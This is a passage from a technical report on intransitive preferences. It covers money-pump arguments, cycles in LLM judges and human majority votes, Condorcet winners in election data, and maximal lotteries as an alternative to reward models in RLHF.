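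Ann owns C again, but she has three cents less. If her preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the offers until she runs out of money. She saw each trade as an improvement, yet together they left her worse off by her own standards. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists conclude from such arguments that violating transitivity is irrational. They name Peter Fishburn, who developed a theory of utility without transitivity, among those who disagree.

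One reply is that if Ann knows which offers are coming, she can see that accepting them all will return her to C with less money, and she can refuse one. Defenders of the argument answer that she then has to turn down a trade that, taken on its own, she would prefer to make. They have also designed more complicated sequences of offers meant to exploit people who plan ahead.

Another reply is that preferences between pairs of options don't determine what someone should do when all three are available. Ann may prefer C to A when choosing between only those two, but not want to trade A for C if she has just given up C on the way to getting A. The argument works only if she treats each trade as if the others had not happened. Someone who takes her earlier trades into account can have the same pairwise preferences and keep her money.

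Critics also point out that if a trader can exploit Ann, she has a practical reason to change how she trades, but it doesn't follow that any of her three preferences is mistaken. A person whose tastes change can lose money in the same way if the trader times the offers well, and few people would call a change of taste irrational. The money pump seems to be a good argument against acting on every pairwise preference in turn, but a weaker one against having those preferences, and it doesn't identify which one Ann should give up.

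### Learning from a person whose choices cycle

When a system that learns from comparisons encounters a cycle, the right response depends on the cause. If the person's circumstances change, as the professor's did, the system is missing information and should find out where she is teaching that day. A single score for each meeting place would hide a preference that is easy to satisfy once someone asks about it.

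The case for treating a cycle as an error is stronger when the person has overlooked something. Tversky's participants could not see the exact probabilities, and someone who learned that gamble E paid 37 cents more on average than gamble A might decide to choose E consistently. But fitting one score per gamble, which ranks the gambles by Borda score when every pair is equally common, would not make this correction. For Tversky's first participant, the Borda scores from A to E are 0.51, 0.54, 0.46, 0.49 and 0.50. The fit would narrowly put B first and treat all five gambles as nearly equal, even though the participant had clear preferences between most pairs. It would remove the cycle without showing what the participant would want on reflection.

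The result can be much worse if developers ask only about neighbouring gambles. Multiplying the fitted odds along the series then gives a 99.7% chance of choosing A over E, when the actual figure was 15%.

The hardest case is a person like some of May's students, who may know everything relevant and still have no overall ranking. Nobody has shown that such a person is making a mistake. Keeping their pairwise preferences would preserve the cycle, but it wouldn't settle which option to choose. A researcher can't tell which of these cases applies from the comparisons alone, but might find out by following up, for example by showing the person all three options together or by pointing out the cycle and asking whether they want to change an answer. It seems unwise to treat every cycle as noise before asking.

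### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models in place of human judges because they are cheaper and faster. In a typical benchmark, the judge sees a prompt and two models' responses and picks the better one. To save work, the benchmark may compare every model with one fixed baseline model and rank the models by how often they beat it. That ranking can depend on the choice of baseline if the judge's preferences are not transitive.

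*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts. The judges compared responses from four sets of three models, some with large differences in quality and some with small ones. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and the results were averaged. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive results on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%.

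Most of these results were not cycles. Xu and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie if the average preference was between 47.5% and 52.5%, and counted several patterns with ties as non-transitive, such as when the judge prefers A to B but finds C equal to both. When they removed the tie category, leaving only true cycles, the rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality.

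Much of the remaining problem is linked to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. For the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts. Only one of these prompts produced a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Position bias may not have caused all 22, because order probably matters most when the responses are close, and close responses would be more likely to produce cycles anyway.

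Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less dependent on order. The number of prompts with consistent verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria left cycles at 23. Both judges are old, and their rates may not apply to newer models.

Cycles on individual prompts mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole benchmark. They compared 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and found no cycle between models. The ranking still depended on the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position under every baseline. The strength of a preference matters here as well as its direction. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, yet they beat Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time, while GPT-4o's beat them 68% of the time.

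To avoid choosing a baseline, Xu and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament, comparing every model with every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Round-robin scoring makes the ranking less arbitrary but, like the Borda count, it averages over cycles instead of removing them, so the scores still depend on which models take part.

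Yu and colleagues tried to remove cycles by changing the judge's training data. They reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max had a non-transitivity rate of 68% as a judge, but this figure measures something different from the low rates that Xu and colleagues found. For each prompt, Yu and colleagues drew a network of the judge's preferences between responses, and treated a pair as a two-way link if the verdict depended on the order in which the responses were shown. They then counted every response that belonged to a loop, apart from loops made up entirely of ties. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C but gives inconsistent verdicts on A and C, all three responses count. In a ranking of seven responses, a single reversed verdict between the first and the last makes the rate 100%.

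Their method ranks the responses within each loop by number of wins and discards the comparisons that disagree with that ranking, which removed about 20% of the training data. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a rate of 50.5% when trained on the remaining data and 64.3% when trained on all of it. Removing a random 20% made little difference, so the choice of comparisons mattered. Filtering made the judge more consistent but barely more accurate, as its agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The method also assumes that the discarded comparisons were mistakes, although Yu and colleagues' own example of rigour, vividness and richness shows how a judge could reach them by applying reasonable criteria.

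### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer an explanation for cycles in language models that resembles the one Regenwetter and colleagues gave for people. A model may have learned several consistent orderings from the many people who wrote its training data, and it may use different orderings on different occasions. Its combined answers can then form a cycle.

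Chawla and colleagues asked seven openly available models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. They then checked whether the models' choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers x to y 70% of the time and y to z 60% of the time, it should prefer x to z at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, as does any model that adds the same kind of independent noise to one score per item.

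Violations were more frequent than a single noisy ordering would predict, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the instructions and the order of the items fixed, so position bias can't fully explain the excess. The excess ranged from almost nothing when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities to a substantial amount when OLMo 3 7B chose whom to sacrifice. Their test only approximates each item's unknown score, using its average win rate, so the smallest excesses are weak evidence.

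Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models to each set of answers. Each component has its own scores and its own probability of being used for an answer, and it sometimes chooses at random. On pairs of items left out of the fitting, the mixture predicted the answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest improvements on half-lives and moral choices.

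Components can disagree because of a conflict of values or a mistake about a fact. In the moral choices of human participants, the largest component favoured saving children and pregnant women, while another, with a weight of 26%, favoured saving people of high status. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared cities by population, its main component ranked Denver 41st, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third. Denver was actually 19th among large US cities, so this disagreement was factual confusion and there is no reason for a system to respect it.

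Hidden orderings may not explain every cycle, however. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put practically all its weight on one ordering, even though the earlier test had found too many violations for a single ordering there too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the components exist inside the models. They also compared the mixture only with single-ordering models, not with a model that allows a real cycle. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a mixture of rankings, so it always obeys the triangle inequality. If a language model chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time, no number of hidden orderings could reproduce its choices.

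## When consistent people form an inconsistent majority

Even if every judge has a transitive ranking and reports it without error, the majority's preferences can still form a cycle. This happens with Condorcet's three groups, but he designed that example to produce a cycle. How often cycles occur elsewhere depends on how many people vote and how similar their rankings are. Cycles are very likely when a few people rank many options at random, and rare in large elections. Nobody seems to have properly measured how often they occur when people compare AI responses.

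### Random rankings of three responses

Calculations of how often cycles occur usually assume an impartial culture, in which each judge draws a ranking at random and every ranking is equally likely. Three responses have six possible rankings, so three judges have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle forms only if the judges hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one each, or the reverses of those three. Either set can be divided among the judges in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations (1 in 18, or 5.6%) produce a cycle.

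As the number of judges grows, the chance rises towards 8.8%. If coin tosses decided the three contests, it would be 25%, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. Transitive rankings make cycles rarer because a judge who prefers A to B has probably put B low, and prefers B to C only a third of the time. The correlation between any two steps of the cycle is therefore −1/3. In a very large group, the three vote margins follow a joint normal distribution with these correlations, and the chance that all three have the same sign is

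1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

The cycles in such a group are extremely weak. Every contest is close to a tie. With 10,000 judges, the winner usually gets less than 51% of the vote.

Another common assumption is that every way of dividing the population among the six rankings is equally likely. Liu and colleagues simulated this and found cycles about 6% of the time (the exact figure is 1/16). These populations can be far from evenly split, so their cycles can have large margins. Both assumptions serve as baselines to compare with real data and aren't meant to describe voters realistically.

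A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows. In simulations of the impartial culture with 25 judges, there is none 8.4% of the time with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. With more than three options, a group can also have both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. No scores can match every majority in that example, but a developer who wants to follow the majority can still choose the fourth response.

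### Many responses and few labellers

Language models can produce an enormous number of responses to one prompt, while only a few people may judge them. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the number of labellers, m, at three or more and let the number of responses, n, grow. They prove that under the impartial culture

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of having no cycle at all shrinks exponentially.

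The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. With 100 responses and three labellers, there are 33 groups and one response left over. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, and the groups are independent because they share no responses. The chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%, so there is a cycle somewhere with probability at least 85%. With 300 responses the figure is 99.7%. The true chances are higher, since this calculation uses only 33 of the 161,700 possible groups of three among 100 responses.

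The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labellers this is 1/√n, and a rough calculation, starting with 100 responses, gives the same rate. A response can't be the Condorcet winner if any rival is above it in two of the three rankings. If it is at the edge of the top tenth in all three, any two labellers will both rank about one response above it, since 100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1. It has some chance of winning from there, but little chance from much further down. All three labellers put a given response in their top tenth with probability 1/1,000, so with 100 responses the chance of a winner is roughly one in ten. The same reasoning gives one in a hundred for 10,000 responses.

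Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that this probability falls to zero under the impartial culture, and R. M. May (not the May who studied marriage partners) proved it in 1971. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the exact rate for odd numbers of labellers. Liu and colleagues extended both results to the Luce model, in which some responses can be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, λ. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. The impartial culture is the case where all the weights are equal.

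The groups of three are also independent in the Luce model. We can draw the same kind of ranking by giving each response a random waiting time, which tends to be shorter for larger weights, and ranking the responses from shortest to longest wait. Separate groups then depend on separate waiting times. Liu and colleagues also need the weights to stay between two fixed positive bounds, so that no response becomes overwhelmingly better than the rest as n grows. Their result about Condorcet winners holds even if some labellers have arbitrary rankings, provided that comfortably more than half follow the model.

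They conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately, because no set of scores can match a cycle.

### The population behind the sample

That conclusion depends on whose preferences the reward model is supposed to capture. In the Luce model, a randomly drawn judge prefers response i to response j with probability

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ) = σ(log λᵢ − log λⱼ).

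This is the Bradley–Terry formula, where each response's score is the logarithm of its weight. In every pair, a majority of the population prefers the response with the larger weight, so there are no cycles. A reward model with these scores would predict every pairwise preference probability exactly.

Liu and colleagues distinguish their model from the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, but their formula for the probability of a ranking is the standard Plackett–Luce one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive Bradley–Terry by assuming that a judge perceives each response's true score plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution. Ranking responses by these noisy scores also gives the Luce model. So Liu and colleagues found their cycles in a setting where RLHF's main assumption about people is true.

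The cycles come from sampling only a few judges. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so that in the population A beats B and B beats C by two to one, and A beats C by four to one. Three randomly drawn judges will form a cycle 2.5% of the time. With 101 judges the chance is below 0.1%, because a cycle would require a majority for B over A or for C over A. More judges don't make cycles less likely under the impartial culture, but only because the population there is exactly tied on every pair.

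If a developer wants to know what the population prefers, these cycles are sampling error, and a reward model should smooth them out. A preference model that reproduced them would be fitting noise. The missing Condorcet winners are also sampling error. Liu and colleagues welcome their absence because NLHF without a KL penalty then mixes several responses instead of always giving one. But if one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner in the population, and NLHF applied to the population's preferences would always give that response, so the variety would come from having asked too few people.

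The theorems do apply directly when the labellers are the only people whose preferences matter, such as a committee of three choosing a policy for itself. They leave open whether real populations have cycles. If each of Condorcet's three groups followed its own Luce model, with weights that strongly favoured its ranking, the combined population's majority preferences would cycle no matter how many judges voted. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming a single set of weights for everyone.

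They leave open what happens when the numbers of responses and labellers grow together. Some cycles will probably persist, because packing more responses between the same bounds creates pairs with nearly equal weights, and a sample will order some of those pairs wrongly. These mistakes matter less as the sample grows. With 100 responses, about 2,600 judges are enough to be 99% sure that the sample majority matches the population's on every pair that splits the population 55–45 or more. Every remaining cycle would then include at least one pair close to a tie.

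The bounds on the weights also make the theorems less relevant to language models than they seem. Most possible responses to a prompt are nonsense that practically everyone would rank below a sensible answer. Adding more nonsense might create cycles among the nonsensical responses, but it would hardly affect which response is best.

### Elections and surveys

Ranked-ballot elections are the best large source of evidence, because each ballot shows a voter's preference between many pairs of candidates. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a voting rule based on PageRank, includes counts from four datasets.

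| Data | Elections | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scotland, local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia, state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Condorcet Internet Voting Service, online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls were much smaller than the public elections. Polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, while the American elections averaged about 70,800 voters and five candidates. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may have had ties instead of cycles, since ties are common in small groups.

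Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, analysed about 10,000 of its polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. We would expect roughly this pattern if most cycles came from small samples, but it isn't proof, because larger polls may also differ in their subjects and number of options.

One of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner was for a Minneapolis city council seat in 2021, with about 10,000 voters. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If we treat the voters as a random sample of a larger public, the standard error of each margin is up to 100 votes, so two of the three results could easily have gone the other way. A 2022 school board election in Oakland also had a cycle, and the margin in one of its pairwise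 contests was 48 votes out of about 22,700. Neither election is good evidence of a stable cycle in public opinion, though this doesn't matter for choosing a winner, because an election only has to count the votes cast.

Cycles and ties seem to be more common outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats many kinds of rankings as elections, including sports results and rankings of cities. Overall, 86% of these elections had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. For the city rankings, these figures were 37% and 28%, which leaves 35% in which every city lost to some other city. Cities can rank differently on cost, safety and liveliness.

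### Why shared opinions prevent cycles

The impartial culture is an extreme assumption because its voters have nothing in common. Even slight agreement can prevent cycles in a large group. If 10% of judges rank three responses A-B-C and everyone else ranks them at random, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by an expected 55% to 45%. With 1,000 judges, that lead is about three times the standard error, so a cycle is very unlikely.

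People can also disagree sharply without forming a cycle if their disagreements have a common structure. Suppose judges compare a short, a medium and a long response. Each judge has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Some judges will put the short response last and others the long one, but nobody will put the medium one last. Condorcet's cycle requires each response to be last in somebody's ranking, so it can't occur here.

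The same reasoning works for any number of responses along a line. If an odd number of judges are arranged by their favourite response, from shortest to longest, the middle judge's favourite is the Condorcet winner. It beats any longer response because the middle judge and everyone on the shorter side vote for it, which is more than half of the judges, and it beats any shorter response because the middle judge and everyone on the longer side do. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago reports that voters in partisan elections largely line up from left to right in this way, and that virtually all real elections have a Condorcet winner.

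Single-peaked preferences are one of several structures that guarantee a winner. *Map of Elections* (2024) lists others, including group-separable preferences. For an example of group-separable preferences, suppose a model can refuse a risky request or answer it in one of two ways. Some judges prefer either answer to a refusal, and the rest prefer a refusal to either answer. Nobody ranks the refusal in the middle, so a cycle is again impossible. *Map of Elections* also examined 480 artificial elections from many models of voting. Only 55% had a Condorcet winner, but these included almost all of the elections with single-crossing preferences, another of these structures. Only one of the elections with impartial-culture voters had a winner.

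Judges of AI responses probably fit these structures on some prompts and not on others. Most people will agree about which answer to a factual question is correct. But responses to a request for advice can differ in length, warmth, detail and caution, and people may weigh these differently. With two or more dimensions, single-peaked preferences no longer guarantee a winner, but cycles can still be rare. One spatial model of three-candidate elections treats voters and candidates as points in a space and assumes that voters prefer nearer candidates. In simulations of this model, the chance of a cycle is 5% with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

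### People comparing model responses

There seems to be no good published estimate of how often human majorities cycle over AI responses. Liu and colleagues cite evidence of cycles in voting, but their own contribution is theoretical. Evidence from elections is an imperfect substitute because parties choose a few candidates in advance, while a model can generate as many responses as developers want.

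Ordinary preference data is poorly suited to measuring the rate. If one labeller ranks all the responses to a prompt, the comparisons from that ranking can't contain a cycle, whatever the rest of the population thinks. If a different labeller judges each pair, many cycles will appear by chance. With the weights of 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, using a different labeller for each pair produces a cycle 18% of the time, even though the population's preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

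A useful study would choose prompts in advance, collect at least three responses to each, and have several hundred people from a defined population compare every pair. With about 400 judges, a 55–45 split is two standard errors from an even one. The study would also have to report the size of each majority, because a cycle of 51% majorities has very different implications from a cycle of 65% majorities. Until someone runs such a study, claims that cycles are either pervasive or negligible in human feedback are mostly guesses. The election data suggests that strong cycles across a large population are unlikely for most prompts, but it is weak evidence about prompts on which people disagree along several dimensions.

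### Metrics that vote on models

A small electorate need not be a sample from a larger population. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat the measures in a benchmark as voters and the language models as candidates. They use results on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, from HELM, an evaluation framework that records both accuracy and efficiency. On the formal logic subject, they found this cycle.

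| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Output length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If each measure counts as one vote, the majority preference is a cycle. Adding voters would not resolve it, because there are only these three measures. Someone has to decide how many seconds and bytes a gain in accuracy is worth.

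Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects and call the problem "not rare". But they searched through different sets of three measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle. This condition is easy to meet because HELM covers 23 models, which form 1,771 groups of three. Three measures that ranked the models at random would produce about 98 cycles in a single subject. The result shows that most subjects contain cycles, but not that a typical group of three models forms one.

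They also tested how often the rankings were single-peaked, a structure that prevents cycles. This held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%). Averaging each model's ranks always avoids cycles, but it has the same weakness as the Borda count. When they added Llama-2 to a group of 15 models in world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

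### Non-transitive dice

Models can also beat each other in a circle when judges agree completely about the responses. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, where everyone prefers the higher number. Three policies each choose at random among three responses:

- the first gives 2, 4 or 9;
- the second gives 1, 6 or 8;
- the third gives 3, 5 or 7.

When the first policy meets the second, its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, and its 9 beats all three responses, so it wins five of the nine comparisons. The second policy also beats the third in five out of nine, and the third beats the first in five out of nine. Non-transitive dice follow the same pattern. No die is the best choice if the opponent picks second, because the opponent can always pick another die that wins more often than not.

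Scores can describe every preference between responses in this example, and if each response's number is its score, all three policies average 5. The cycle arises because a win rate counts how often one policy beats another and ignores by how much. This matters for leaderboards that compare models by win rate, but a developer still has a best policy, because one that always gives response 9 never loses.

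Munos and colleagues also reuse the nine numbers as marks that three judges give to three responses. Each judge compares only their own marks, which raises the majorities from 5/9 to 2/3 and produces Condorcet's original cycle. There is no longer a ninth response that everyone likes best, because each judge has a different favourite.

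## Choosing by a game: the maximal lottery

When majority preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another one. The same is true of the moves in rock-paper-scissors, where a player can avoid losing on average by choosing each move with equal probability. Likewise, if the payoffs are majority margins, some random mixture of responses wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival on average. Social choice theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery.

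### The margin game

Two players each name a response to the same prompt, without seeing the other's choice. If the first names y and the second names y′, the first scores M(y, y′) and the second loses that amount. In the earlier example with five judges and three colours, a player who names blue against red scores 0.2, because three judges prefer blue and two prefer red.

Players can also choose at random. If the first player draws from a distribution p and the second from a distribution q, the first player's average score is

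M(p, q) = Σ_y Σ_z p(y) q(z) M(y, z).

The margins are skew-symmetric, meaning that M(z, y) = −M(y, z). The same is true of the averages, so M(q, p) = −M(p, q). If both players use the same distribution p, then M(p, p) = −M(p, p), so M(p, p) = 0. A player can therefore break even on average by copying the opponent's distribution.

It follows that neither player has an advantage. The first player can't guarantee an average above zero, because the second could copy. The second can't hold the first below zero, because the first could copy. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the most that the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second can hold them. Both numbers must therefore be zero, and so at least one distribution p satisfies

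M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every distribution q.

Any such p is a maximal lottery, and if both players use one, they are in a Nash equilibrium. There can be several maximal lotteries. For example, if two responses split the judges evenly, every mixture of the two qualifies. But *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports that the maximal lottery is unique in almost all cases, including whenever an odd number of voters submit strict rankings.

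Since M = 2P − 1, an average margin of at least zero means a win rate of at least 50%. If we draw a judge at random, one response from p and one from any rival policy, the judge is at least as likely to prefer the response from p as the rival's. (If the two responses are the same, each gets half a win.) We only need to check this against each single response, because p's win rate against a mixture is an average of its win rates against single responses.

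Even with this guarantee, most people may prefer another response to the one they get. With Condorcet's three equal groups, the maximal lottery picks each response a third of the time. Whichever one it picks, two-thirds of the judges would have preferred the same alternative.

A policy that answers many prompts, and can treat each one separately, also uses a maximal lottery on every prompt in equilibrium. If it didn't use one on some prompt, an opponent could beat it there and copy it on all the others.

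### A cycle of three responses

Suppose A beats B by a margin of c, B beats C by a, and C beats A by b. Each small letter is the margin of the contest that the matching response is not in. The lottery's average scores are then

- b · p(C) − c · p(B) against A,
- c · p(A) − a · p(C) against B,
- a · p(B) − b · p(A) against C.

None of them can be negative. If we multiply the first by a, the second by b and the third by c, and add the results, everything cancels and the total is zero. The multipliers are all positive, so each score must itself be zero. This gives

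p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = a : b : c.

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Condorcet's example all three margins are 1/3, so the probabilities are equal.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this case on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They simulated 2,048 comparisons by people whose preferences between red, green and blue form a symmetric cycle. After training with a method that approximates the maximal lottery, the model named each colour about 33% of the time. After RLHF on the same data, it always named the same colour, which was green in the run they reported.

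The results are less intuitive when the groups differ in size. In an earlier example, 45% of judges ranked the responses A-B-C, 30% ranked them B-C-A and 25% ranked them C-A-B. A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.1. The maximal lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. This is not proportional representation, since C is chosen four times as often as B even though only 25% of judges rank C first and 30% rank B first. C gets a large share because A beats B heavily and only C beats A, so a lottery with much less C would lose to a rival that always gave A.

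Now compare this lottery with a policy that always gives C.

| Group | Share of judges | Chance of preferring the lottery's response to C |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 45% | 80% |
| B-C-A | 30% | 30% |
| C-A-B | 25% | 20% |

The average is exactly 50%, as the guarantee requires. But the second and third groups, who make up 55% of the judges, would usually prefer C. If every judge cast one vote for the policy more likely to suit them, the policy that always gives C would win.

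The guarantee therefore applies only to the average comparison, so a majority may still prefer a rival policy. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, considered votes in which lotteries compete directly. For example, two parties might agree to toss a coin between Smith and Jones to stop Brown from winning. Such votes can also produce cycles, but Brandl and colleagues observe that the problem disappears if the average margin decides each contest.

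### Slightly unequal groups

The formula also explains the example by Munos and colleagues in which a small change in the population changes which response scores highest. The example has three types of people, each with a preference about only one pair of responses. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. On the other pairs, they pick each response half the time.

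Let type 1 make up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. People with no preference about a pair split evenly, so each margin equals the share of the one type that has a preference. So y₂ beats y₁ by 1/3 − ε, y₁ beats y₃ by 1/3 + ε/2, and y₃ beats y₂ by 1/3 + ε/2. These margins add to 1, so the formula directly gives probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2 each for y₁ and y₂, and 1/3 − ε for y₃.

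The fitted reward follows the Borda scores, which are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. The table compares the two approaches without a KL penalty for ε = 0.01, 0 and −0.01.

| Share of type 1 | Maximal lottery (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3% | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | y₁ |
| 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | three-way tie |
| 34.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% | y₂ |

When type 1's share grows by two percentage points, the lottery's probabilities change by at most two points, while a policy that maximises the reward switches from always giving y₁ to always giving y₂.

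Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. The example supports this less well, because y₂ becomes more probable when type 1 becomes rarer, even though only type 1 prefers y₂ to anything. Only y₃ loses probability, and type 1 has no preference about it. A mixture may give several kinds of people something they like, but its probabilities don't track how common each kind is.

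### When the lottery picks a single response

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. Call the winner w, and suppose that a lottery p sometimes picks something else. Against an opponent who always names w, p scores zero when it picks w and less than zero otherwise. Its average score is negative, so p can't be maximal.

The converse holds if no two responses are tied. Suppose that one player always names y, the other always names z, and neither can gain by switching. Either player could get zero by copying the other, so neither scores less than zero, and M(y, z) = 0. Without ties, y and z must be the same response. No other response can beat y, or a player would switch to it, and none ties with y, so y beats them all. Liu and colleagues prove both directions for NLHF. They credit Duersch and colleagues (2012) with a similar result for symmetric zero-sum games in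 general.

A maximal lottery mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle alone is not enough, as the earlier example by Liu and colleagues shows, because three responses can form a cycle while a fourth beats them all. Each entry is the share of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
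| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

The lottery always gives y₄, the Condorcet winner. Without y₄, the three-response formula would give y₂ two-thirds of the time and y₁ and y₃ one-sixth of the time each. Judges would prefer y₄ to a response drawn from that mixture 52% of the time.

The majorities in this table are narrow, and the lottery can change abruptly when one of them flips. If y₃ beat y₄ by 51% to 49% instead of losing by the same margin, there would be no Condorcet winner, and the lottery would choose y₃ half the time and y₂ and y₄ a quarter of the time each. This change of two percentage points would cut y₄'s probability from 100% to 25%. The gradual shift in the example by Munos and colleagues therefore depends on no majority flipping.

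When there is no Condorcet winner and no ties, the lottery mixes at least three responses, because a mixture of only two would lose to whichever of the two beats the other. The lottery also never picks a response from outside the Smith set. If it did, an opponent could beat it by using the same lottery with those responses removed. The opponent would break even when the original lottery picked from the Smith set and win on average when it didn't.

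However, the maximal lottery can give a response in the Smith set zero probability. In an example from Liu and colleagues, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄, and y₄ beats y₁, so all four belong to the Smith set. In addition, y₂ beats y₄ and y₃ beats y₁, and every majority is two to one. The lottery chooses y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probability one third each and never chooses y₄, which beats y₁ but loses to y₂ and y₃.

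The maximal lottery tends to mix only a few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 options, in which the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. It would rarely randomise at all in large public elections, since almost all of the elections counted earlier in this report had a Condorcet winner.

### Computing the lottery

When the responses can be listed, a standard linear program finds a maximal lottery. The unknowns are the probabilities p(y) and a number v, the worst average score of the lottery against any single response:

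maximise v, subject to

- Σ_y p(y) M(y, z) ≥ v for every response z,
- Σ_y p(y) = 1,
- p(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

The best possible v is always zero, so any other answer indicates an error in the matrix. For 100 responses, a computer can easily solve the program, which has 100 probabilities and needs 4,950 margins. Collecting enough comparisons to estimate those margins is the hard part.

Small estimation errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. If every estimated margin is within 0.04 of the true one, the computed lottery scores at least −0.04 against any rival, which means it wins at least 48% of the time. This holds even if a small error flips a close majority and changes the lottery completely. In the four-response example, a developer who wrongly believed that y₄ still beat y₃ would always give y₄. This would remove the variety in responses, but y₄ would still win at least 49% of the time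 against any rival.

A language model has too many possible responses to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses 100 pieces long. Developers therefore have to approach the equilibrium by training on sampled responses, usually with a KL penalty that also changes the game.

### From voting theory to language models

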